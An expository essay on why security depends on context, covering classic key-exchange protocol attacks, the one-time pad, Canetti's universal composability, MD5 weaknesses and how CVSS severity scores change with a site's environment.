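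A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages. A key-exchange protocol lets two parties who share no secret agree on one over a network that strangers can tap, so they can encrypt what they say next. Giving every pair of users a key in advance is impractical on a large network, since 10,000 users would need about 50 million keys. Instead, each user keeps one long-term key and gets a new, short-lived session key for each conversation. The long-term key is therefore used little, so an eavesdropper has less to study.

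In the usual notation, "A → B: X" means that A sends X to B, and {X}K means X encrypted under the key K. A and B are conventionally called Alice and Bob, though both are usually programs. In *Protocols*, a chapter from a later edition of his textbook, Ross Anderson advises reading the arrow as a hint about what the designer intended, because an attacker may intercept the message or send it himself.

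A nonce is a number used once. If Alice sends out a new nonce and gets it back encrypted under a key she shares only with Bob, she knows the reply is not an old recording. One early prepayment electricity meter, widely used in South Africa, checked nonces badly. It checked only that each code differed from the last one, so a customer with two cheap codes could keep getting electricity forever by entering them alternately.

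### Four parts of an environment

Canetti, Meadows and Syverson (2002), in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, define a protocol's environment as a combination of four factors:

- the intentions and capabilities of an attacker
- the applications that use the protocol
- the functions on which the protocol depends, such as encryption and the generation of random numbers
- other similar protocol runs with which the current one may interact.

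This definition treats the application as part of the environment, whereas Courtney named the two separately. The difference matters little in practice, because both definitions require someone to describe the application. Canetti and colleagues complain that most protocol analysis covered a very hostile attacker but assumed the messages ran in isolation, which leaves out the other three factors.

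### The shared-key protocol and a stolen old key

Needham and Schroeder's *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978) published two of the earliest protocols for distributing keys over a network. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could put a computer on every communication path and alter, copy, replay or forge messages. They also assumed that nobody could readily discover a key by exhaustive search or breaking the cipher, and that each party had a secure place to compute. They called the protocols examples rather than fully engineered solutions.

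In their shared-key protocol, Alice shares a long-term key Kas with a trusted server S, and Bob shares a long-term key Kbs with S. Kab is the new session key, and Na and Nb are nonces.

1. A → S: A, B, Na
2. S → A: {Na, B, Kab, {Kab, A}Kbs}Kas
3. A → B: {Kab, A}Kbs
4. B → A: {Nb}Kab
5. A → B: {Nb − 1}Kab

Alice asks the server for a key to use with Bob. She can tell from her nonce in the reply that the message is new, and from Bob's name that nobody changed her request on the way. The reply also contains an encrypted packet that only Bob can decrypt. She forwards it to Bob, who finds the session key and Alice's name in it.

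Needham and Schroeder saw that Bob, unlike Alice, could not tell whether an intruder was replaying an old packet unless he remembered every key she had ever used. They therefore added messages 4 and 5, in which Bob sends a nonce encrypted with the session key and expects it back with one subtracted.

In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that an attacker who obtains an old session key can impersonate Alice to Bob if he also recorded message 3 of the conversation that used it. He resends that message to Bob, who answers with a nonce encrypted under the old key. The attacker decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and sends it back, and Bob accepts him as Alice. The attacker needs neither long-term key and can repeat the attack indefinitely.

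The attack works if old session keys do not stay secret. Messages 4 and 5 prove that the other party knows the key, but that party must be Alice only if nobody else has ever learned it.

### The public-key protocol and a dishonest partner

Needham and Schroeder's other protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can decrypt it. The full version has seven messages, four of which only fetch public keys from a server. The remaining three do the authentication, with Pa and Pb as the public keys of Alice and Bob:

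1. A → B: {Na, A}Pb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Pa
3. A → B: {Nb}Pb

Only Bob could have read Na, so its return convinces Alice that Bob is there. Likewise, the return of Nb is supposed to convince Bob that Alice is there. Alice and Bob can then combine the two nonces into a shared secret.

Gavin Lowe published an attack on this protocol in 1995, seventeen years after it appeared. It works only if Alice starts a session with someone dishonest, here called Mallory (M), whose public key is Pm:

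1. A → M: {Na, A}Pm
2. M → B: {Na, A}Pb, with Mallory posing as Alice
3. B → A: {Na, Nb}Pa
4. A → M: {Nb}Pm
5. M → B: {Nb}Pb, with Mallory still posing as Alice

Mallory cannot read Bob's reply in step 3, but Alice can. She finds her own nonce in it, takes it for Mallory's answer, and sends him Nb encrypted with his public key. In their lecture *Authentication Tests*, Guttman, Thayer and colleagues (2002) ask whom the attack fooled. It fooled Bob, who believes that only he and Alice know the two nonces. Alice was not fooled, because she meant to share both with Mallory. If Bob were a bank, Mallory could now give it orders in Alice's name.

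Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes {Na, Nb, B}Pa. Alice is expecting Mallory's name, finds Bob's, and stops.

Mallory has no more power over the network than the intruder Needham and Schroeder considered in 1978, but he is also a legitimate user, with his own key and a partner willing to talk to him. According to Canetti and colleagues, Needham and Schroeder had assumed that people would try to communicate securely only with those they trusted.

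### Broken protocols or a changed question

Anderson says the shared-key protocol is still controversial almost forty years later. He thinks it is simplistic to say that Needham and Schroeder just got it wrong, and has some sympathy with Susan Pancho and Dieter Gollmann, who argue that the assumptions shifted. In 1978 computer security meant keeping bad people out, whereas designers now expect the enemy to be among the users. Anderson writes that "the protocol remains sound" under the original assumptions. Anderson and Bond say much the same in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation* about the gap that Denning and Sacco used. They write that exploiting it was "not necessarily an attack", because the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

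Needham was harder on himself. In 1987 he and Schroeder published *Authentication Revisited*, a note that set out the criticism and offered a solution. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) presented a formal logic for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message, and applied it to the shared-key protocol. The proof stopped at the step where Bob opened his packet, because nothing in it was known to be new, and they could continue only by assuming that Bob believed the key was fresh. They called this "a serious weakness" and wrote that Needham and Schroeder "did not realize they were making" the assumption.

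The two attacks deserve different verdicts. It seems fair to call the shared-key protocol broken, even though the 1978 claim for it may be literally true. Session keys should not leak if every computer is secure and nobody can break the cipher. But Needham and Schroeder were worried about replays and added two messages to stop them, so Denning and Sacco defeated something the protocol was meant to do. Designers also cannot warn users about an assumption that they themselves have not noticed.

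Lowe's attack is a better example of a changed question. Needham and Schroeder offered their service to "principals that choose to communicate securely". Eleven years later, Burrows and colleagues sharply criticised the shared-key protocol but still made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy parties. Specialists in 1989 evidently considered leaked keys part of the problem, but not dishonest partners.

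The public-key protocol of 1978 fails on an open network where anyone can register, whether or not its inventors made a mistake, so someone choosing a protocol today can leave that historical question open. Anderson asks whether the threat model is realistic and, if so, whether the protocol deals with it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises designers, in its *Protocol Design Principles white paper*, to establish a protocol's uses and users first and then the specific threats it will face.

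A protocol can also become insecure so slowly that a whole industry misses it. When organisations such as IBM and VISA set standards for bank cards in the early 1980s, their engineers assumed that the magnetic strip contained nothing secret and that only trustworthy equipment would read it, so they encrypted the PIN on its way to the bank but not the card data. By 1993 banks had put authentication codes on the strip, and shops had card terminals. An employee at a filling station near Utrecht tapped the line from the card reader and watched customers type their PINs, which gave him everything he needed to commit fraud. A gang later did the same at perhaps 200 British filling stations.

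The standard attacker that researchers now use is probably not final either. He controls the network, may work with dishonest users, and may learn old session keys, but he does not usually break a key while the conversation is still going on. Canetti and colleagues describe an attack on a very early version of SSL, a protocol for securing web connections, in which he does. That version offered both weak and strong ciphers, partly because of American export rules:

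1. A client and a server agree on a key for a session with a weak cipher, and the attacker breaks the key.
2. When the client reconnects, the attacker uses the same key to open a new session with the server, under a strong cipher and in the client's name.
3. The server demands a signature. The attacker passes the demand to the client, who takes it for part of the reconnection and signs.
4. The attacker forwards the signature and gains any privileges that the server reserves for clients with strong encryption.

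### An application that breaks a protocol

A protocol can also fail when the attacker has learned nothing new. Whitfield Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener published the station-to-station protocol in 1992. Alice picks a secret number x and sends Ra = αˣ, while Bob picks y and sends Rb = αʸ, where α is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large public prime. Each raises the other's value to their own secret power, so both arrive at the same key, K = αˣʸ. An eavesdropper who sees only Ra and Rb cannot feasibly work it out. To show who they are, Alice and Bob also sign the two values:

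1. A → B: Ra
2. B → A: Rb, {Bob's signature on Rb, Ra}K
3. A → B: {Alice's signature on Ra, Rb}K

Charlie intercepts Ra and sends it to Bob as if it were his own. Bob replies to Charlie, who forwards the reply to Alice unchanged. Alice finishes the protocol and believes, correctly, that she shares K with Bob. Bob thinks he is talking to Charlie and waits for Charlie's signature encrypted under K. Charlie can produce the signature but doesn't know K, so he can't encrypt it. Canetti and colleagues consider it debatable whether this alone counts as an attack.

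They then add an application, based on an idea of Victor Shoup's. Monitoring devices around a building prove that a guard is present, much like the keys that night watchmen used to turn on their rounds. The server sends a random challenge, and a device encrypts it under the session key if somebody operates it. The device doesn't check what the challenge looks like, which is reasonable because a challenge should be unpredictable. If Alice is such a device and Bob is the server, Charlie can now finish:

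1. He signs Ra and Rb with his own key and sends the signature to Alice as a challenge.
2. Alice encrypts it under K and returns it.
3. Charlie forwards the result to Bob, who has been waiting for exactly this message.

From then on, Bob credits Charlie whenever Alice encrypts a challenge, so Charlie can stay at home while someone else does the rounds. Charlie has gained no new power, but the monitoring application does the one operation he could not do himself.

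Adding the intended recipient's name to each signature prevents this, so one could still blame the protocol. Canetti and colleagues therefore try a much stricter version of the Needham-Schroeder shared-key protocol, in which each message includes an encrypted fingerprint of its sender, recipient, protocol name, run number and position in the sequence. A recipient can always tell whether a message is the right one. The researchers consider this about as strong a requirement as anyone could put on a protocol.

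The protocol still fails if the monitoring application uses the session key before the protocol finishes. Suppose Alice starts using the key as soon as she receives it, and raises an alarm only if the protocol has not finished after a reasonable time. An attacker blocks message 3, so Bob never receives the key. The attacker then computes the fingerprint that belongs in message 4, which he can do because nothing in it is secret, and adds a nonce of his own. He sends both to Alice as an application challenge. She encrypts them under the session key and returns them, and he sends the result back to her as message 4. Alice accepts it, raises no alarm, and believes she has completed a handshake with Bob.

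### Protocols that share a key

A neighbouring protocol can make a key exchange insecure, just as an application can. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who writes a new protocol that uses the same keys as the target protocol. The new protocol may be very strong by itself, but one of its messages helps him break the old one. Canetti and colleagues state the general result that, for any cryptographic protocol, it is possible to construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided the two share secret information.

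Canetti and colleagues add that these constructed protocols are not always realistic, though Kelsey and colleagues found many that were. In a message quoted in Keromytis's reply *Re: chosen protocol attack* (1997), Kelsey said he had struggled to find an existing case until participants at a workshop gave him several.

Anderson's example is a pornographic website that asks visitors to prove their age by using their phone to sign a random number. The site's criminal owners order gold coins from a dealer in a visitor's name. The dealer sends transaction data to sign, and the site shows this to the visitor as the "random number". When he signs it, the criminals get the gold. It is sensible to sign a random number to prove who you are, or to sign a transaction to approve it, but using the same key for both is dangerous.

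Anderson and Bond found a similar fault in the banks' security modules, which gave out PINs only in encrypted form. The modules could also encrypt a communications key under a cash machine's key, but they treated the cash machine's key and the PIN key as the same type. A programmer could therefore submit an account number as if it were a communications key and have it encrypted under the PIN key, which produced the number from which the bank derived the PIN. Each function was harmless alone, and a modern module may have 30 to 500 functions.

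The general result means that the class of settings E in the security claim defined at the start can never include every setting. A protocol that is secure in every setting would have to remain secure alongside another protocol designed to break it using its own keys. Canetti and colleagues mention an even simpler counterexample, an environment that releases all the secrets.

Guttman and colleagues cite a theorem that offers a narrower guarantee: protocols cannot interfere with one another if their encrypted messages are kept distinct, for instance by including the protocol's name in each. The theorem assumes perfect ciphers, but designers can check that the messages are distinct, whereas they have no hope of ensuring that no harmful protocol exists.

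### Changing the protocol or its surroundings

Canetti and colleagues offer six rules of thumb. People who move a protocol to a new environment should check it against the threats there. Applications should not use a protocol's keys unaltered or before the protocol has finished. As far as possible, a protocol should withstand the release of secrets, even obsolete ones. It should interact only with protocols whose messages identify where they belong. The sixth rule is to make any fix to the environment as close to the protocol as possible.

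Some of these rules constrain the protocol and others constrain its surroundings, and designers can often choose between them. The Denning-Sacco attack, for example, can be repaired either way. Denning and Sacco had the server put the time in both Alice's reply and Bob's packet, so that Bob could reject an old one. This also cut the protocol from five messages to three, as listed in Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key*. Kerberos, which descends from the Needham-Schroeder protocol and is now part of Windows and Linux, also uses timestamps. But timestamps work only if the computers' clocks agree, and an attacker may be able to disturb the clocks. Needham and Schroeder had deliberately avoided relying on a single network clock. Their own 1987 repair starts the exchange with Bob, so that he can contribute a nonce and use it to recognise a fresh packet. This makes the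 protocol more elaborate, but it works without synchronised clocks.

Changing the protocol is usually the better choice when possible, because the designer controls it and every user benefits. Lowe's repair only adds a name to one message, whereas the alternative is to ensure that no one ever starts a session with a dishonest party. The rebuilt shared-key protocol shows the limits of this approach, since there was almost nothing left in it to strengthen and an application that acted too early still made it insecure.

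Constraints on applications are not always practical. A system with tight deadlines may not be able to wait for the protocol to finish, and a company that buys ready-made software cannot add identifiers to its messages. The sixth rule is a compromise. In the station-to-station case, the designer could ask the programmers of every future application to check its challenges, but one of them would eventually forget. It is easier to put a wrapper around the protocol that derives two unrelated keys from K, one for the protocol's own messages and one for the application. Alice's device would then encrypt Charlie's signature under a key that cannot be used to finish the protocol with Bob. The wrapper has to be built only once for each implementation, and IKE, the internet's standard key exchange at the time, already separated its keys in this way.

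Much of this advice aims to make a protocol depend less on its context. Anderson advises that a message's meaning should depend only on its content, so the message should include everything important, such as the names of the parties. Abadi and Needham (1996), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, caution that their design principles are neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness, although following them would have prevented a number of published errors. Canetti and colleagues left open whether there is a minimal set of requirements on an environment that would keep a protocol secure alongside everything else if it is secure in isolation. Canetti had already begun a different approach, a framework later known as universal composability, for security proofs meant to hold in a very wide range of environments.

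## Cryptographic proofs meant to hold in every environment

Courtney's principle would be false if someone could prove a mechanism secure in every environment, and cryptographers have proved theorems that seem to show this. One shows that no amount of computing power can break a cipher called the one-time pad. Another, by Ran Canetti, is about protocols that stay secure when run alongside any others, unlike the early key exchange protocols.

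### The one-time pad

The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender combines the message with the key bit by bit using exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. The receiver combines the result with the same key to get the message back, because the key combined with itself gives all zeros.

The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gives a tiny example in which the only possible messages are yes and no. Under one key the sender transmits 0 for yes and 1 for no, and under the other key the reverse. An enemy who intercepts a 0 knows that it means yes under one key and no under the other, and the keys are equally likely. If he thought beforehand that yes was 70% likely, he still does. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. For every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*,

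$$\Pr[m \mid c] = \Pr[m]$$

so the enemy's beliefs are the same before and after he sees the ciphertext. When the message has *n* bits, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, namely *m* ⊕ *c*, and each key has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Every ciphertext is therefore equally likely, whatever the message. The calculation doesn't mention the enemy's computers, so it holds even if he has unlimited time and manpower.

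Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages. The two sides must therefore share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined, and exchange it by some safe route, such as a messenger. He thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command.

In the security claim defined at the start, A can now include attackers with any amount of computing power, and e is zero. But the policy covers only the secrecy of the message. Suppose a bank accepts payment orders encrypted with a one-time pad. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago show how an attacker can turn PAYALICE$1 into PAYDAVID$1 without the key. He computes ALICE ⊕ DAVID and XORs the result with the part of the ciphertext that holds the name. When the bank decrypts the order, the key and ALICE both cancel, leaving DAVID. The attacker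 has to know the original name and its position, but he learns nothing new about the message, so Shannon's theorem still holds even though the bank pays David.

The settings are also narrow, because each key may encrypt only one message. If a sender reuses a key, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the key. This leaves the two messages combined with each other, and he may be able to separate them.

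The Soviet Union made this mistake during the Second World War. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short history from the NSA, American cable companies had been collecting encrypted Soviet messages since 1939. Nobody seriously tried to read them until February 1943, because the system was supposed to be unbreakable. But as the German army advanced on Moscow, the company that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages. The Soviets sent the duplicates to users far apart, and Hatch (2022) writes that the reuse was not apparent to any of them.

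Even with the reused pages, American analysts had to invent new techniques and then break a code underneath the cipher. They read only about 3,000 of many thousands of messages, often only in part, but that was enough to identify more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence. A code clerk who used each of his pages once had followed the rules, but his messages were still at risk because the factory had printed duplicate pages.

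The textbook chapter *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, from *The Joy of Cryptography*, warns that a security proof "holds only within one specific attack scenario". It lists questions that the one-time pad's proof doesn't address, such as how Alice and Bob get a secret key and how Alice knows she isn't writing to an impostor.

### Canetti's definition

Early definitions of security for protocols usually considered a single run, and many proved inadequate once other protocols were running too. Researchers could add each new environment to the definitions, but the definitions would keep growing and would cover only the environments somebody had thought of. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) instead analyses one run in isolation, under a definition strict enough for the protocol's security to carry over to other environments.

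Commitment is a useful example. Alice wants to choose heads or tails now and reveal her choice to Bob later. On paper, she would put it in a sealed envelope. Canetti's definition compares a protocol for this with an imaginary helper that cannot fail, and the comparison has four parts:

- The **ideal service** is the imaginary helper. Alice gives it her choice, and it tells Bob that she has committed. It reveals the choice only when she asks, and ignores any attempt to change it.
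- The **real protocol** is the sequence of messages that Alice and Bob exchange without the helper, while an attacker watches the network and may control one of them.
- The **simulator** is an attacker on the ideal service. It has to reproduce everything the real attacker could show for his efforts, using only what the service reveals.
- The **environment** is a program that represents everything else, including users, other protocols and their attackers. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and can communicate with the attacker at any moment. At the end it outputs 1 or 0, as its guess about whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or the ideal service.

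A protocol π securely realises an ideal service F if for every attacker *a* there is a simulator S such that no environment *z* can tell π with *a* from F with S. In symbols,

$$\forall a\;\; \exists S\;\; \forall z:\quad \bigl|\Pr[z \to 1 \text{ with } \pi, a] - \Pr[z \to 1 \text{ with } F, S]\bigr| \text{ is negligible}$$

where *z* → 1 means that the environment outputs 1. All three programs must run in a reasonable time. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter *k* grows (roughly, as keys get longer), the difference eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², and every other fixed power of 1/k.

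Suppose an attacker could read Alice's choice before she revealed it. The environment gave Alice that choice, so it could have the attacker report it and output 1 if the report was correct. With the ideal service, the simulator could only guess and would be right half the time. The environment would therefore output 1 more often with the real protocol, and the protocol would fail. The definition also covers harms that nobody has thought to list, because an attacker who can do some damage to a protocol that meets it could do the same damage to the ideal service.

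Canetti proves that it is enough to consider one simple attacker, which only carries messages between the environment and the protocol, because the environment can run any cleverer attack itself. He also proves that allowing a different simulator for each environment does not weaken the definition. This equivalence did not hold in earlier versions of the framework, which limited a program's running time differently, so the strength of a guarantee for "every environment" depended partly on how the framework defined an efficient program.

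The composition theorem applies to larger protocols that use π as a component. Suppose a designer has proved an auction protocol secure assuming bidders have perfect envelopes, and then replaces each envelope with a run of π. The theorem guarantees that no environment can tell the new auction from the old one, even if many runs of π overlap and the attacker controls their timing. The proof replaces the envelopes one at a time. If an environment could distinguish *t* real runs from *t* envelopes with an advantage of δ, some environment could distinguish a single run from a single envelope with an advantage of about δ/t. Since the advantage for a single run is negligible, δ is also negligible for any feasible number of runs.

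Canetti writes that protocols in his framework "maintain their security in any context". Taken literally, this contradicts Courtney.

### What "any context" leaves out

Canetti's theorem is compatible with the result from Canetti and colleagues that someone can build a harmful neighbour for any protocol, because such a neighbour must share secrets with its victim. The theorem requires the inner parts of a protocol to ignore messages from outside their own session and to send nothing out of it. Two protocols that use the same long-term signing key don't meet this requirement. Canetti calls such arrangements common and leaves them to extensions of the framework.

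The ideal service serves as the security policy, and somebody has to choose it. *Universally Composable Commitments*, by Canetti and Fischlin, defines a service for sealed promises that reveals to the attacker that Alice has made a commitment to Bob. A protocol can reveal this too and still satisfy the definition, which is harmless for a coin toss but perhaps not for a secret takeover bid. The chosen service may also be useless, since Shapiro's program that reliably paints the screen red would realise a service specified to do only that.

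An analyst must also decide which parties an attacker can take over, and when. Canetti's basic model doesn't include takeovers, so the analyst adds them by specifying how each party behaves after one. Canetti and Fischlin let the attacker take over parties partway through a protocol. One of their protocols is secure against this only if Alice erases certain random numbers before she sends her commitment. A computer that makes automatic backups might keep those numbers. Canetti and Fischlin also sketch a version that needs no erasure but depends on an extra mathematical assumption.

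The usual definition also limits attackers to feasible computation, so a proof may depend on the difficulty of a problem such as factoring large numbers. Canetti describes stricter variants that allow attackers unlimited computation. The standard guarantee describes security as keys grow, so an engineer can't use it alone to decide how long a key should be today.

A security proof covers physical leaks only if the analyst included them in the model. If a chip's power consumption gives away its key, a proof whose model omits power consumption doesn't apply to that chip. Programming errors are a similar problem. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that a single error can make the most secure system completely insecure.

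Canetti lets designers restrict which outside programs may call a protocol, and says that a tighter restriction makes security easier to prove but the protocol harder to use.

### Why a sealed promise needs outside help

For some tasks, no protocol can meet Canetti's definition by itself. Canetti and Fischlin proved this for commitments that involve only a sender and a receiver. Their argument has two steps:

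1. Suppose Alice is dishonest and only passes on messages that the environment writes for her. The environment secretly picks heads or tails and follows the honest procedure for committing to it. In the ideal version, the simulator has to give the service a choice at this point, before anyone has revealed one. It must therefore be able to work out the choice from the messages alone.
2. Now suppose that Alice is honest and Bob is dishonest. Bob runs the simulator's program on her messages and learns her choice before she reveals it.

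So if the simulator can read the commitment, Bob can too, and if it cannot, the protocol fails the definition. Older proofs often avoided this problem by letting the simulator rewind the other side and try again, which a real Bob could not do. Canetti's simulator cannot rewind the environment, because the environment represents protocols that other people are running.

The solution is to give the simulator an advantage that Bob lacks. Canetti and Fischlin assume a common reference string, a public string that someone generates properly before the protocol starts. In their first protocol, it includes a random string σ of 4*n* bits and the descriptions of two generators, G₀ and G₁, each of which stretches a seed of *n* bits to 4*n* bits. Alice picks a random seed *r*. She sends G₀(r) to commit to 0, or G₁(r) ⊕ σ to commit to 1, and later reveals the bit and the seed. To change her mind she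 would need two seeds such that

$$\sigma = G_0(r_0) \oplus G_1(r_1)$$

There are 2²ⁿ pairs of seeds but 2⁴ⁿ possible strings, so a random σ allows this with probability at most 2⁻²ⁿ.

Someone who chooses σ dishonestly can pick the two seeds first, calculate σ from them, commit by sending G₀(r₀), and reveal either bit later. The simulator uses this trick, and the generators also have secret keys that would let their owner read other people's commitments. Canetti and Fischlin acknowledge that the security proof therefore requires full trust in whoever generates the string. In this first protocol, every commitment also uses up a fresh part of the string, whereas their second protocol can reuse the string.

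A group of helpers can replace a trusted reference string if most of them stay honest. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, used a reference string for a much wider range of joint computations. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, removed the need for trusted set-up by changing the definition of security. A cryptographic commitment that meets Canetti's original definition still requires trust in something outside the protocol, and whether that trust is reasonable depends on who made the string or who the helpers are.

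### Whether MD5 is insecure everywhere

Even if nothing is secure in every context, some mechanisms might be insecure in every context. MD5, a hash function that reduces a message of any length to a 128-bit fingerprint, is a natural candidate because engineers routinely call it broken. Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, reviewed the attacks on it for the IETF, which publishes internet standards.

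Most of these attacks find collisions, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and by 2007 a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4 could find one in ten seconds or less. Collisions are dangerous for digital certificates because an authority signs only a certificate's fingerprint. An attacker can prepare a harmless certificate and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, get the harmless one signed, and copy the signature to the harmful one. Turner and Chen therefore ruled out MD5 for digital signatures.

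In HMAC, the sender hashes the message together with a secret key shared with the recipient, hashes the result with the key again, and sends the final fingerprint with the message to show that nobody has altered it. An attacker without the key can't calculate these fingerprints, so he can't search for collisions on his own computer as he could with the hash function alone. The best attack that Turner and Chen reported on HMAC with MD5 needed 2⁹⁷ queries, which would take about five trillion years at a billion a second. It only distinguished HMAC-MD5 from HMAC with a random function, and there was no obvious way to forge a message with it.

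Using a secret does not always stop the collision attacks, which also worked against APOP, a way of logging in to a mail server with a password. MD5 was still adequate for two other uses in 2011. The best attack for finding a message that matches a given fingerprint took about 2¹²³ steps, far too many for anyone to carry out, and Turner and Chen still accepted MD5 as a check against accidental errors.

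RFC 6151 sees no urgent need to remove HMAC-MD5 from existing protocols, but advises against using it in new ones. This is sensible even without a known practical attack, because a new design can easily use a better hash function, and keeping MD5 available makes it more likely that someone will later use it for signatures. The RFC also asks every protocol that uses MD5 for any purpose to state what security it expects from it, which turns Courtney's principle into an instruction to engineers.

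"MD5 is broken" is therefore true as a statement about collisions. Two files that collide on one computer collide on every computer, just as Shannon's theorem is true everywhere. But what an attacker can do with a collision depends on how people use the fingerprint.

A cipher with only one possible key comes closer to being insecure everywhere. Shannon included this case in his theory and noted that it has no secrecy, because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader. But he assumed that the enemy knows the system and intercepts the message, so even this cipher is insecure only relative to a policy and an attacker.

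### Comparisons that survive without a context

People can still rank some mechanisms without choosing a context. Mechanism M₁ is at least as good as M₂ if every security claim that is true of M₂ is also true of M₁, so that M₁ is secure in every context where M₂ is. Someone who can show this can recommend M₁ over M₂ on security grounds without asking how or where the buyer will use it.

Canetti's definition is best understood as a comparison of this kind. A proof that π realises F shows that π can replace F, with negligible loss, in any environment the model allows. A designer can therefore rely on the comparison without knowing where people will use the protocol. If π₁ can replace π₂, and π₂ can replace π₃, then π₁ can replace π₃, and the losses add up. Whether F is what an auction house needs is a separate question, which only someone who knows the auction house can answer.

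Many pairs of mechanisms cannot be ranked this way. The Chicago slides recommend a practical alternative to the one-time pad. It stretches a short key into a long one and adds a tag that reveals tampering. An enemy with unlimited computing power could break this alternative but not the pad. However, the pad has no such tag, so a thief could alter payment orders without being detected. A general worried about future codebreakers and a bank worried about altered payments should therefore choose different mechanisms.

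Even an obvious ranking may depend on the policy. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs never gives a thief more guesses than one with no limit, so it is at least as good at keeping him out of the account. But if the policy is that customers can always get their money, the machine with no limit is better, because a customer who mistypes her PIN three times still has her card.

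## Severity scores for software flaws and how a site changes them

Security teams also want a ranking of software flaws that works without a context. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Each has an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and practitioners call the flaws CVEs. No security team has time to deal with every flaw at once. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the most widely used way to rank them is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10.

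### What the base score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) belongs to FIRST, an American non-profit that supports incident-response teams. In version 3.1, an analyst, often at the vendor, rates a flaw on eight criteria to get its base score. Four concern the attack: how close the attacker must be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person must act first. The fifth, called scope, is whether the damage can spread to parts of the system under a different access-control authority. The last three are the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high.

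FIRST describes these qualities as intrinsic to the flaw and constant across user environments. This seems to contradict Courtney, but the base score already assumes a context, the reasonable worst case. Analysts must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If an attack works only in one configuration, they assume the software is in that configuration. They therefore make the same pessimistic assumptions about attackers and settings for every user.

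A site can then use the environmental metrics to replace any of the eight ratings with its own, for instance because a machine is harder to reach than the vendor assumed. It can also state how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability on that machine.

### A worked score

For a flaw that does not change scope, the version 3.1 formula has two parts:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

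$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [\,1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\,]$$

AV, AC, PR and UI stand for the four ratings of the attack, and C, I and A for the three losses. Each rating has a fixed number. The score is the sum of two parts, one for the attack and one for the losses, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the network can exploit it easily, without privileges or another user's help, and gain complete control. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. High losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability count as 0.56 each, so its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8, and any score of 9.0 or more is "critical".

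If an attacker can reach the machine only locally at one site, AV falls from 0.85 to 0.55 and exploitability to 2.515, so the score is 8.4, or "high". "Local" means that the attacker must be at the keyboard or logged in through a remote terminal, so a firewall alone isn't enough to justify that rating. Version 3.1 keeps the "network" rating even for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only from inside a company's own network.

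If the site also has little to lose, a low requirement halves each loss value from 0.56 to 0.28. The impact becomes 6.42 × (1 − 0.72³) = 4.024, and the score falls to 6.6, or "medium".

| Site | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network, ordinary needs | 3.887 | 5.873 | 9.8 |
| Local access only, ordinary needs | 2.515 | 5.873 | 8.4 |
| Open to the network, low needs | 3.887 | 4.024 | 8.0 |
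| Local access only, low needs | 2.515 | 4.024 | 6.6 |

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026 by CVSS SIG, the group that maintains the standard, gives the screens in a company cafeteria as an example of low needs. They show a public menu, and if they fail, employees can ask the staff about lunch. For a hospital with high needs, the formula would multiply each loss by 1.5 but cap the result, so the hospital's score for this flaw would stay at 9.8. The environmental metrics can raise other scores, for instance if a vendor assumed that an attacker needs administrator rights and the site has removed that restriction.

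CVSS does not recommend any action, so analysts must often rely on a fixed cut-off such as 7.0, according to *Prompting the Priorities* (2025). Under that rule, local access or low security needs alone would leave this flaw on the urgent list, but together they would take it off. That gives a lot of weight to a small difference in score, since FIRST accepted deviations of half a point when it fitted the formula to experts' ratings of real flaws. A combination the experts considered "high" may therefore score as low as 6.6.

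### Version 4.0 and its labels

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, released in November 2023, replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. The second rating can include harm to people. Analysts now rate conditions that happen to make an attack harder, such as a brief window of time, separately from defences meant to stop it.

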